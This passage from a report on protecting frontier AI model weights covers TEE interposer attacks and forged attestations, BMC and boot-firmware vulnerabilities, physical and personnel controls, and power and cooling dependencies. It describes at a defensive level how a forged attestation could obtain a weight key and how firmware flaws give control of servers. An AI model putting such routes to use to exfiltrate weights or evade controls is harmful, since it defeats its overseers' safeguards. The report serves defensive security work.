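TEE.fail extended this to DDR5 and so to nearly all the server processors then on sale with a TEE. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 with tweezers and a soldering iron. With keys from a fully updated Intel machine, they could forge attestations for programs that ran without protection. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads outside any TEE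 while passing NVIDIA's checks. They did not need to break the accelerator, because the checks relied on the processor to attest to the connection and they could forge that attestation.

Intel and AMD both responded that their processors are not meant to stop such physical attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps these attacks out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update to existing chips can change the encryption engine. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, and neither does its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for Battering RAM. Both companies had already said that a TEE assumes a physically secure building. By their own account, then, their processors lack the protection against physical attack that RAND asks of a TEE at SL4 and SL5.

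When academics reported a way to run their own code on the security processor inside AMD's chips, which again required physical access, AMD said the attack was outside its threat model but fixed the flaw anyway. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates dated December 2, 2025 for several server processors. AMD could fix that flaw by updating firmware, but the encryption engine is built into the silicon, and in September 2026 *TEE Anchor* still judged it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

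### From a stolen key to a stolen model

Nobody in these projects tried to extract a frontier model. The attacks recovered keys, which are tiny. The TEE.fail equipment monitors one memory channel on a machine with 16, and the technique works on data that can take only a few different values. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each of which would hold eight two-byte weights. Even if each weight had only 1,000 plausible values, a block would have 1,000⁸, or 10²⁴, possible contents, far too many to list and compare.

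Battering RAM demonstrates an attack that does not depend on guessing values, but it does so on the older DDR4 memory. None of the three attacks involved accelerator memory, where the weights are held nearly all the time.

Having to tap several servers is another obstacle. A hypothetical server with eight accelerators, each with 200 gigabytes of memory, can hold at most 1.6 terabytes. A four-terabyte model would need at least three such servers, and a perfect tap on one would yield less than half the model.

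A thief with a forged attestation avoids all of these obstacles. The forgery makes the thief's machine look like a protected server running approved code, so the key management system sends it the weight key, which decrypts the whole model. The thief still needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key management system. The encrypted copy may be the easier of the two to get. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a company can store it less securely, for example in ordinary cloud storage.

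The thief does not have to open a server in the data center. Attestations can be forged with any processor, so a thief could buy a genuine server, take it apart at home and present its identity to the key management system. If that system accepts every genuine Intel processor, guards at the data center would not stop the attack.

The company can address this by keeping a list of its own processors and releasing keys only to those. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, along with checks that a machine is in a secure location, and report that several blockchain projects are adopting them. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organization vouch for its machines. This should be easy for an AI company, provided that someone records every processor on delivery and removes it from the list before disposal, since a discarded processor that was still listed would pass the check.

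With a list in place, the thief needs one of the listed machines inside the building, but tapping a single server might be enough. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all share one master key inside their TEEs. They used the interposer on one computer to extract its private key, which gave them the master key for the whole network without needing a forged attestation. A lab that sends the same weight key to every server has a similar design, and could reduce the damage by encrypting each server's share of the model under a different key.

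Confidential computing helps protect against administrators, hacked operating systems and technicians who don't tamper with the hardware. It does not stop a technician who installs a device for a capable attacker. The equipment costs less than one accelerator, so only access is hard to get.

### What the SL5 draft asks of people and racks

Thiergart and colleagues try to make that access very hard to get. Their draft puts all the protected machines in "Red Zones", windowless rooms with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocked doors that lets through one person at a time. Phones, cameras and anything wireless stay outside. Motion sensors cover the interior, and guards have to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or 15 if it is locked away.

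The rule that two authorized people must always be present is meant to stop a corrupt technician. Suppose a site has 40 cleared employees and a foreign state has recruited two of them. A technician working alone has a 1 in 20 chance of being a recruit. If the site pairs people at random, the chance that both are recruits is 2/40 × 1/39, or 1 in 780. The benefit disappears if the two recruits can ask for the same shift. The NIST text behind the draft recommends rotating the people who approve sensitive commands for the same reason.

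A second person also has to know what to look for. An interposer is a small board surrounded by other small boards, and an escort with the highest clearance but no hardware training may watch a vendor's engineer install one without recognizing it. The draft therefore adds inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. It also has the company test a sample of new accelerators to confirm that the rest of the server cannot read their memory and that they reject unsigned firmware.

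The draft requires the company to vet everyone with access. It sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels and requires a disclosure form modeled on the one US government employees fill in for a security clearance. The top two levels also require interviews with the employee and with references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company cannot investigate people the way a government can, and they leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict the monitoring they propose.

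Racks that hold the weights need metal enclosures that cut radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The enclosures contain emissions but don't stop someone who has the key to the rack. To protect against someone who opens the machine itself, the draft calls for tamper protection on the accelerator, both during and after manufacturing. It leaves the choice of mechanism to the chip maker and the customer.

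The draft leaves open whether chips that meet its requirements will exist in time. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's tasks and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Until someone builds such a module, protection against a hostile technician consists mostly of other people watching. The draft lets the company's security chief certify that the arrangements are good enough, but expresses uncertainty about how much this certification is worth compared with a government inspection.

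## What can management networks and firmware reach?

Someone outside the building can control a server from below its operating system, usually through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's main board with its own processor, memory and network connection. Administrators reach the BMCs of thousands of machines over the management network.

In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) says that one BMC login gives access to a server's keyboard, screen, power switch, firmware updates and text console, and lets the user choose which disk the server starts from.

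### The chain beneath the operating system

The BMC runs whenever the server has mains power, even if the server is switched off, so it starts before the main processor has run anything. When an administrator switches the server on, the main processor runs the boot firmware, which prepares the hardware and loads the operating system. On most servers, this firmware follows the UEFI standard. Accelerators and network cards run their own firmware. According to *AI is Critical Infrastructure*, a post by Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, one AI server can contain parts from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware.

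| Link in the chain | Who writes it | Who installs it | What it could read or change on an ordinary server |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | A specialist such as AMI, or the server maker, often starting from the open-source OpenBMC | The operator's administrators | Power, startup settings and other firmware; on some models, main memory |
| Boot firmware | A specialist such as AMI, Insyde or Phoenix, and then the server maker | The operator's administrators, often through the BMC | Main memory while it runs, and the operating system it loads |
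| Accelerator firmware | The accelerator's designer | The operator's administrators | The weights in accelerator memory and the protections around them |
| Network card firmware | The card's maker | The operator's administrators | Traffic through the card, and main memory unless the server restricts the card's access |
| Update service | The firmware or server maker, which holds the signing key | The operator, which downloads from it | Whatever the firmware could, on every machine that accepts the update |

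The signing key in the last row is a secret number that the maker uses to mark its updates as genuine. Devices that check signatures accept only updates signed with that key, so whoever controls it can write firmware for all of them.

Researchers have shown that a baseboard management controller (BMC) can read a server's main memory. On HPE's iLO 4 controller, Moore describes a 16-megabyte window onto that memory that requires no program on the server and that the operating system cannot detect. In 2019 researchers used this kind of access on a locked machine to recover the keys of NotPetya, malware that encrypts disks. A four-terabyte model would fill such a window 250,000 times, but an encryption key takes up about 32 bytes, so a thief would probably look for the key. Moore found reading memory harder on machines with the more common BMC chips, and the server's own settings can block it.

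An easier method for an administrator is to start the server from their own disk image. The restart clears the weights from memory, but the administrator can alter the startup files and wait for the server to load the weights again. With confidential computing, the altered server should fail attestation and never receive the key.

Guo and Tomlinson rank tampering with firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centers, because malicious firmware survives reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. They list leaked credentials, insecure remote interfaces, memory bugs and ways to cross from the baseboard management controller (BMC) into the server. Their source is NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits.

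Malicious boot code can sit in a disk's startup partition or in a flash chip on the main board. Guo and Tomlinson write that an attacker can plant it after breaking into the BMC, or by renting a whole physical server. Eclypsium demonstrated a similar attack in 2019, showing that a cloud customer could leave malicious BMC firmware on a server for the next customer. The confidentiality of weights on a rented server therefore also depends on the previous tenant.

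### Administrators and makers

Both the site operator's administrators and the firmware maker can misuse a BMC, and a company needs to consider them separately. If an AI company moves its model from a cloud provider's building to its own, the provider's administrators lose their access and the company's staff take over. The firmware maker usually stays the same, because the new servers come from the same few suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the small number of AI hardware vendors also weakens the buyer's bargaining position, so a company may struggle to insist on inspecting their code.

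A flaw in an operator's tools can expose its BMCs even if the firmware is sound. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes such a flaw in Ironic, software that operators use to set up servers. A user with permission to deploy a machine could send raw commands to its BMC. Operators could fix the flaw by updating Ironic.

A company can guard against a corrupt administrator by vetting staff, requiring two people for sensitive commands and recording every session. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the category for systems that can take over all the others. These measures don't change what the maker put in the firmware, so the company also needs to examine the code, decide which updates to accept, or find another supplier.

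Some flaws let an administrator choose what code runs, as the firmware's maker does. Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) lists an August 2026 flaw in IBM's version of OpenBMC that could, under certain conditions, let someone with a BMC administrator's login run their own code through the update process. The operator and the maker can also be the same company. Moore notes that the largest cloud companies also use OpenBMC. A customer who leaves a provider that writes its own version stops depending on that company as both operator and maker.

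Isolating the management network is harder than a network diagram suggests, because many boards can send the BMC's traffic through the server's ordinary network port, so both share one cable and one set of access rules. Moore points out that the board's designer builds in this option years before anyone plans the network, and that a command to the BMC can switch it on.

### The AMI MegaRAC flaw

AMI's MegaRAC is among the most widely used BMC firmware. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes CVE-2024-54085, a flaw the company discovered in MegaRAC. AMI rated its severity 10.0, the maximum. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* dates the disclosure to March 11, 2025.

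The flaw was in how a BMC recognizes the server it is attached to. MegaRAC accepted requests from that server without a password. An attacker elsewhere on the network could forge part of a web request to make it seem to come from the server, and the BMC would then grant full administrative control.

According to Eclypsium, an attacker with that control could install persistent malware, rewrite the boot firmware, move to other machines on the management network, raise voltages until parts failed, or trap servers in a restart loop that the operator could not stop remotely. Anyone who could reach the management network could therefore use the flaw to sabotage servers and, on those without confidential computing, to reach the weights.

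NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists MegaRAC versions from 12 to before 12.7 and from 13 to before 13.5 as affected. It also names nine products from the storage company NetApp. Eclypsium, quoted in return2ozma's forum thread *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, lists AMD, Ampere Computing, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Huawei and Nvidia among the makers that use this line of firmware, though some of their products may not have had the flaw.

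After AMI wrote a patch, each server maker had to build it into its own version of the firmware, and then each operator had to install that version. More than three months after the disclosure, Network World's *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* reported that companies were still waiting for complete patches from their vendors. An operator waiting for a patch can restrict access to the management network but cannot repair the firmware.

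On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing "evidence of active exploitation" but naming no attackers or victims (CISA, 2025). It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. Federal agencies had until July 16 to apply a fix or stop using the product. No public report links the flaw to stolen model weights.

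A mistake in AMI's genuine firmware gave attackers roughly the access that a malicious maker could have built in, so they didn't need to corrupt AMI.

### What researchers found in 2026

In one month, Moore's team used 38 billion tokens of language model work to examine BMC firmware from 40 vendors. They confirmed 123 findings, rating 9 critical and 14 high, and drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. Most of the flaws require a valid login to exploit, but the team found four combinations of flaws, on three vendors' firmware, that gave administrator control without one. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from Moore's company runZero, lists HPE, Dell, Supermicro, AMI, Fujitsu and OpenBMC among the affected products.

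The team also looked at about 130,000 management devices on companies' internal networks. Known flaws made 8% of them easy to exploit without a password, and the new flaws raised this to 29%. 47% would send a scrambled form of an account's password to anyone who requested it, and an attacker can then try to guess the password on their own computers. That weakness is part of the specification for IPMI, an old management protocol, and has been public since 2013. A frontier lab may well run its network better than the average company in the sample, but it buys from many of the same vendors.

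Moore's results also suggest that sabotage is easier than theft. By combining flaws, the team often gained full control of the BMC's software, but replacing its firmware was difficult, and getting from the BMC into the server was harder still. Someone with administrator access to the BMC can switch off the server immediately.

Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), which relays an October report by Ars Technica, describes CVE-2026-97631, a boot firmware flaw with a severity of 9.5. The faulty code is in EDK II, an open-source project on which AMI, Insyde and Phoenix base their boot firmware. Microsoft's hardened version of EDK II also included it. An attacker can use the flaw to run code before the operating system and its defenses start. That code runs only once, but it can install other code that runs at every start.

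The researchers at Anthropic and Google who found the flaw had agreed to keep it secret until January 2027. In September, AMI published a proposed fix that described the flaw, which forced the project to issue a public warning in October. Skilled attackers can now study the fix to build an attack, while operators wait for thousands of hardware makers and cloud providers to update their products. AMI's early publication could expose even an AI company that had never bought anything directly from AMI.

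### One supplier for most BMC chips

Different brands of server often contain a BMC chip from the same company. Harris and Harris (2025) wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, that the Taiwanese company ASPEED supplied 70% of the world's BMC chips. They wrote that every Nvidia DGX server had one, although the part was modular in the newer Blackwell systems.

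Moore's work supports the claim that ASPEED chips are widespread but doesn't measure their market share. His team ran firmware from four vendors on an emulated ASPEED chip and found ASPEED parts in several generations of Supermicro machines. Dell's latest controller uses a different chip. The 70% market share figure is therefore plausible, but it comes from one report that doesn't give its counting method.

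One design decision at such a supplier can affect many brands. ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips shipped with certain internal connections switched on by default. These connections let any program with full control of the server read and write all of the BMC's memory, though firmware can switch them off. Researchers published the problem in January 2019, and Moore says that affected parts continued to ship for years. Because the attack goes from the server to the BMC, a tenant who rents a whole machine might use it to reach the operator's management network.

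Harris and Harris expect Chinese intelligence to target ASPEED, but this is a forecast, not a report of a compromise. They call for an American alternative simple enough to audit and a wider range of suppliers. As with firmware makers, having more suppliers would reduce the risk of outages more than the risk of theft.

### Servers without an administrator's login

Some operators try to remove the administrator from the trusted computing base. Amazon's Nitro System, which runs its cloud servers, moves networking, storage and management functions onto separate cards that Amazon designs. Amazon says its staff cannot log in to the underlying machine or read a customer's memory. For maintenance they can use only a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data, and the system logs each use.

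Amazon hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design in late 2022, and NCC Group reported finding no gaps that would compromise these claims. Because the review covered the architecture, it is good evidence that the design makes sense but weaker evidence that every server follows it.

Nitro makes a corrupt administrator much less dangerous to secrecy, though one can still stop a machine. But the people at Amazon who write and sign the Nitro firmware could in principle restore the access that the design removes. Amazon both makes and operates this layer, and for customers its internal checks on new firmware matter more than its rules for technicians.

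The claims do not automatically extend to accelerators. NCC Group reviewed the interfaces for managing the host, while the weights spend most of their time in the memory of accelerators, which run firmware from their designer. Amazon designs its own Trainium chips, but if it uses NVIDIA's, the customer has to trust NVIDIA as well.

Large accelerator boards also have their own management controllers. BitNinja (2025), a server security company, summarized a flaw in the controller on NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that let someone with access to the server's BMC gain greater privileges. The summary is short and machine-written, and it does not establish that anyone could read weights this way. NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to block that path. Still, a company that asks an operator about administrator access should ask about both the server's controller and the accelerator board's.

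### Signed boot, open code and custom chips

Signed boot makes each stage of startup check the signature on the next one before running it. If an attacker breaks into a server and replaces its boot program with their own, the server should refuse to start it. However, the attacker may find a genuine signed program with a known flaw. *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), a warning from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws, describes attackers copying such a program onto the server. The server accepts its signature, and the attacker uses the flaw to run code before the operating system starts.

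The remedy is to keep an up-to-date list of signed programs that the server should no longer trust. In June 2026, CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) announced that old Microsoft-signed startup programs would go on the list. Most came from version 0.9 or earlier of the open-source shim project.

Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) warns that someone with physical access could reopen a vulnerability in AMD's security processor by reinstalling firmware from before a 2024 patch. To prevent this, a server needs to reject old firmware versions as well as unsigned ones.

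Signature checks can be flawed. Moore found a vendor whose firmware read its signature-checking key from a file that an attacker could replace. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* reports two BMC flaws that the security company Binarly discovered after Supermicro patched an earlier one. A Binarly researcher said the flaws could give attackers lasting control of Supermicro machines, including those in AI data centers.

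Companies that use open firmware, such as OpenBMC or EDK II, rely less on the vendor's word. They can read the code, build their own copy and repair a flaw without waiting for the vendor, but they still have to find the flaws. OpenBMC had a login bypass with a severity of 10.0 in 2021, and *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's blog, announced further critical flaws in September 2026. Moore expects OpenBMC to become the usual choice and already finds it in products from Supermicro, Dell and Nvidia. The industry may therefore replace several closed programs with one open program that everyone has to patch at once.

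A hardware root of trust is a component that software cannot alter and that checks firmware before the server runs it. Guo and Tomlinson consider it effective against attacks on boot firmware. Many servers have one from the chip or server maker, but a few large companies design their own, as Google did with its Titan chip. A company with its own chip can decide which firmware its servers will start, so an update signed by the maker but not approved by the company will not run. This greatly limits what a thief could do with the maker's signing key.

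A custom chip would not have stopped the AMI attack, because the company would have approved the vulnerable version along with everyone else. It also adds its own designers and factory to the trusted computing base. The chip sits on the server's main board, while the accelerator checks its own firmware against its designer's key. An AI company that doesn't design its own accelerators therefore still depends on the accelerator's designer for secrecy, whoever runs the management network.

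## What do power and cooling suppliers control?

Power and cooling suppliers control whether and for how long the machines can run, but they can't reach the weights as long as their control systems stay off the servers' network. How bad an outage is depends on how long the site can manage without the missing supply, which can be only seconds, and how long a replacement takes, which can be years.

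### From the power plant to the chip

Power plants feed high-voltage transmission lines, which utilities own and a regional grid operator coordinates. The lines end at a substation on or beside the site, where large transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear (heavy switches and circuit breakers) then distributes the power among the halls, and power supplies in the racks convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

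The site also has its own backup power. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the servers to batteries when the grid voltage sags, and diesel generators take over if the power stays off. According to the *Incident Review* from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, the batteries only have to cover short disturbances or the time it takes to start a generator. Some sites use central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts, while others put units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. A 100-megawatt site would need at least 20 of the large units or 25,000 of the small ones, so losing one matters far more in the central design. Some sites replace the batteries with a heavy flywheel that keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine starts.

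The table follows a hypothetical 100-megawatt site. The times are rough, and a spare part in the yard can reduce years to days.

| Stage | Who controls it | How long the site runs without it | Time to repair or replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants and transmission lines | Generating companies, transmission owners and the grid operator | Until the diesel runs out, often a day or two | Hours or days for a fallen line; many years for a new one |
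| Substation and main transformers | The utility or the site's owner | The same | Two to four years for a new large transformer |
| Switchgear in the site | The site's operator | Minutes, if the generators feed through it too | Months to more than a year |
| Diesel generators | The operator, with a fuel supplier and a service firm | Indefinitely, while the grid works | One to two years |
| UPS and batteries | The operator | Until the next dip in voltage | Months |
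| Rack power supplies | The hardware owner | Not at all, for that rack, once its spares fail | Hours, from stock |

At 100 megawatts, the generators would burn about 25,000 liters of diesel an hour. Two days' supply is 1.2 million liters. Once that ran out, a 30,000-liter tanker would have to arrive about every 70 minutes. In a regional blackout, hospitals and water plants would order from the same suppliers.

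Large power transformers are the hardest of these parts to replace, because few factories make them, mostly to order. A company that can afford a spare should buy one. Unlike an extra copy of the weights, a spare transformer improves availability without giving thieves another chance to steal the weights.

Backup equipment can also cause an outage. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US research center, described a failure that began with a blown inverter (the part that turns battery current into mains current) in one UPS. The diesel generators started, but that UPS did not switch over to them. All three sets of chillers and water pumps shut down, the data center overheated, and staff began switching off computers. They restored power by connecting the affected equipment directly to the utility, which left it exposed to the next dip in voltage. Staff did not yet know why all three sets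 had stopped.

### Why a dense rack overheats in seconds

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A 100-megawatt site therefore has to remove almost 100 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs.

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant absorbs heat as it flows through a metal plate on top of each accelerator. A coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger, passes the heat to a separate water loop that runs through the building. Larger pumps send that water to chillers, which work like big refrigerators, or directly to outdoor equipment that releases the heat into the air. Cooling towers do this by evaporating water, and dry coolers do it with fans.

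| Stage | Who controls it | How long a fully loaded site runs without it | Time to repair or replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply | The water utility | Hours to days from tanks; indefinitely with dry coolers | Hours or days for a burst main |
| Chillers and cooling towers | The operator, often with the maker's service firm | Minutes | Days for a rented unit; many months for a new large one |
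| Building pumps | The operator | About a minute | Hours with a spare; otherwise weeks |
| Coolant distribution units | The operator or the hardware owner | Seconds, for the racks they serve | Hours with a spare; otherwise months |
| Plates and hoses in the rack | The server maker and repair technicians | Seconds, for that server | Hours, from stock |

A calculation with plausible but invented numbers explains the shortest times. Suppose an accelerator draws one kilowatt, and the chip, its cold plate and the coolant trapped in the plate together absorb 400 joules for each degree Celsius they warm. When the coolant stops flowing, they would warm by 2.5 degrees a second. An accelerator running 40 degrees below its temperature limit would reach that limit in 16 seconds.

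An older air-cooled rack might draw 10 kilowatts and contain 600 kilograms of metal. If the heat spread evenly through the metal, the rack would warm by about one degree every 30 seconds, giving staff several minutes to react. AI racks now draw more than 100 kilowatts. They are heavier, but most of their metal is too far from the chips to absorb much heat in 16 seconds.

Chips slow down and then switch off when they overheat, so a cooling failure usually stops computation abruptly rather than ruining the accelerators.

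Losing the chillers is less urgent if the pumps keep running, because the cold water already in the pipes still absorbs heat. With 1,000 tonnes of water in the loop, a 100-megawatt site warms it by one degree every 42 seconds, so ten degrees of margin lasts seven minutes. A tank of chilled water adds time in proportion to its volume. Pumps therefore need battery backup, while chillers can wait for generator power if the chillers restart quickly.

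Evaporating water to remove 100 megawatts of heat takes about 3.6 million liters a day. A site can store enough for a day or two, but not for a month. Dry coolers end the dependence on the water utility, but they need more electricity in hot weather, when the grid is often short of power.

Most operators hire specialist firms to service the chillers and cooling towers, and some of that work requires the manufacturer's parts and software. If a firm stops coming, nothing fails that day, but the next fault may take much longer to repair.

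### What usually fails

Power is still the leading cause of serious outages, according to Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026). The institute, which certifies and advises data centers, found that outages per site had declined for the fifth year in a row, though more slowly than before. Uptime Institute also reported the following from its surveys and its records of public incidents:

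- About one in ten operators said their last outage had serious or severe effects.
- In the 2025 survey, 57% said their most recent major outage cost more than $100,000.
- One in five put the cost of their most recent impactful outage above $1 million.
- Failures of outside infrastructure, fiber links among them, are becoming more prominent in publicly reported outages.

Few of the data centers in these figures resemble a frontier AI campus, and operators may be reluctant to report their worst outages. The figures still suggest that equipment accounts for only some outages. Uptime Institute lists failure to follow established procedures as the leading factor in outages caused by people.

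In late November 2025, a cooling failure stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than ten hours. CME's markets run from a data center in Aurora, Illinois, that belongs to the operator CyrusOne. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* reported CyrusOne's explanation that staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded, and temperatures rose.

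De Wet (2025) noted in *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* that the site had N+2 cooling, meaning two more units than the load requires. Spare units protect against a broken chiller, but a mistake in a procedure can affect every unit at once. CyrusOne later installed more backup cooling, according to a statement Dey reported for Reuters. The added cooling gives the site more time in the next failure, but better supervision of the winter procedure would address the cause more directly.

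CME sold the building to CyrusOne and, as Carrier Management (2025) reported, took a 15-year lease there in 2016. The sale gave control of the cooling towers to a company whose worst possible loss from a failure was much smaller than CME's. Operators typically have to compensate a client for such a failure, but the payment can't reopen a market or give an AI lab back its lost time. A company that owns its towers can still forget to drain them.

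### When 1,500 megawatts left the grid

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers. Equipment at each end of the line automatically tried three times to switch it back on. Each attempt met the same fault, and the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds.

None of the faults lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the grid's protection systems cleared each one correctly. During them, nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40% of normal, and data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts responded by switching to their backup supplies. NERC found that the data centers' own controls, not the utility, had disconnected them from the grid.

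Most of the loss came from a rule in those controls. After three voltage dips within a minute, they typically moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. The rule makes sense for one building, because repeated dips wear on its equipment and may signal a longer outage, but many buildings on the same local grid were following a similar rule.

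A grid has to match supply and demand continuously. When a large load disappears, power plants are producing too much, so the frequency rises. The voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. In 2024 both rose, but neither reached a dangerous level. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and settled in about four minutes. The voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports it.

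PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and a large part of the eastern United States, recorded another event of about 1,500 megawatts in the same utility's area on February 17, 2025. A larger one followed on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service and data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts left the grid. PJM said the resulting high voltage then caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to leave. Total demand on its system fell by about 3,800 megawatts. Operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, under the 30-minute limit.

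The backup systems worked in both 2024 and 2026, so the data centers stayed available. But the chair of PJM's operating committee said that the data centers are too sensitive and disconnect too early. On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest event, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for such loads by December 31, 2026. Rules on how long a data center must stay connected through a dip should follow in 2027. Data center operators may then have to rely on their UPS units to smooth out disturbances that they now avoid by disconnecting from the grid.

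### The queue and the right to cut

When a company requests grid power for a new site, the utility and the grid operator study whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the extra load, what upgrades are needed and who will pay for them. The queue for these studies can take years, partly because some developers submit requests in several places for a project they will build only once. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of those coming from data centers.

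At the end of the queue, the company signs an agreement that typically sets the maximum demand, the date when power becomes available, the company's share of the upgrade costs, and the conditions under which the utility may reduce the supply. Under firm service, the utility reserves grid capacity for the customer but can still cut the supply in an emergency. Non-firm service allows cuts whenever capacity is short.

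In the latest federal action, on June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads within 60 days or propose better ones. According to Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, the orders define a large load as a new customer of at least 50 megawatts connected at more than 69 kilovolts. The orders encourage operators to complete studies in 60 to 90 days and to discourage speculative requests through financial commitments that grow as a project advances.

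The orders also encourage grid operators to offer new services to customers who can reduce their use when the grid is short of capacity. A site could take power when it is available while the utility finishes its upgrades. Wilson and Li expect little immediate effect but shorter queues in the long run. The Southwest Power Pool, which serves the central plains, already has a process for large loads, while New York's operator planned to file its changes by December 2026.

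Texas runs most of its grid separately, under an operator called ERCOT, and wrote its own law in 2025. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* deals with the queue by setting a study fee of at least $100,000 and making applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. By default, its connection standards apply to new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts. The law also gives ERCOT several ways to reduce a data center's load:

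- **Backup orders.** Customers covered by the standards have to disclose backup generators that can carry at least half their demand. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can have the utility order such a customer either to run those generators or to use less power.
- **Forced disconnection.** New customers connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025 need a protocol, and any necessary equipment, that lets the utility reduce their load during "firm load shed", the deliberate blackouts that prevent a wider collapse. Critical industrial and natural gas facilities are exempt.
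- **Paid reductions.** Customers of at least 75 megawatts can sell ERCOT a promise to cut demand. They get at least 24 hours' notice and have to stay down until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely recall them.

A backup order does not permit a site to exceed emissions limits. A company whose air permit allows only a few hours of diesel generation a year might therefore have to cut its load even though its generators work.

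Advance notice of a cut in power matters more to an AI company than the cut itself. With a day's warning, engineers can save a checkpoint, move users to another site and slow the accelerators. Suppose ERCOT ordered a site to halve its load for six hours, ten times a year. If computing fell in proportion to power, the company would lose 30 hours of full-load computing, or about 0.3% of the year. Accepting those terms would be well worth it to connect one year sooner. The same ten cuts without warning would be worse, especially for a service that customers expect to be available at any hour.

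These powers also create a new availability dependency, because anyone who can send an order to cut power can stop much of the site. A company therefore has to consider both the intentions of ERCOT and the utility and how they verify such orders.

### Building a power plant instead

A company that generates its own electricity can avoid the queue and some of the grid operator's control. xAI, the AI company now part of SpaceX, has done this on a very large scale for Colossus 2, its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, using turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

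In March 2026, Mississippi regulators gave the plant a permit for 41 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. SpaceX's president described that capacity as the supercomputer's primary source of power, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. About 20 turbines were running before the plant got the permit.

Many small turbines have an advantage over one big generator because losing one of the 41 cuts output by less than 3%. Suppose the data center needs 35 of them, and each is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others (both numbers are invented). More than six would then be out at once about 0.4% of the time, or 34 hours a year. In most of those hours the plant would be only a turbine or two short, and the data center could slow down instead of stopping.

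The six spare turbines don't help if the gas stops. At 38% efficiency, 1.2 gigawatts of turbines burn about 300,000 cubic meters of gas an hour, far too much to store on site like diesel. The pipeline company can therefore stop all the turbines at once. The gas supply may also fail at the same time as the grid. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze gas wells and power plants, and the resulting blackouts cut electricity to equipment that supplied the gas.

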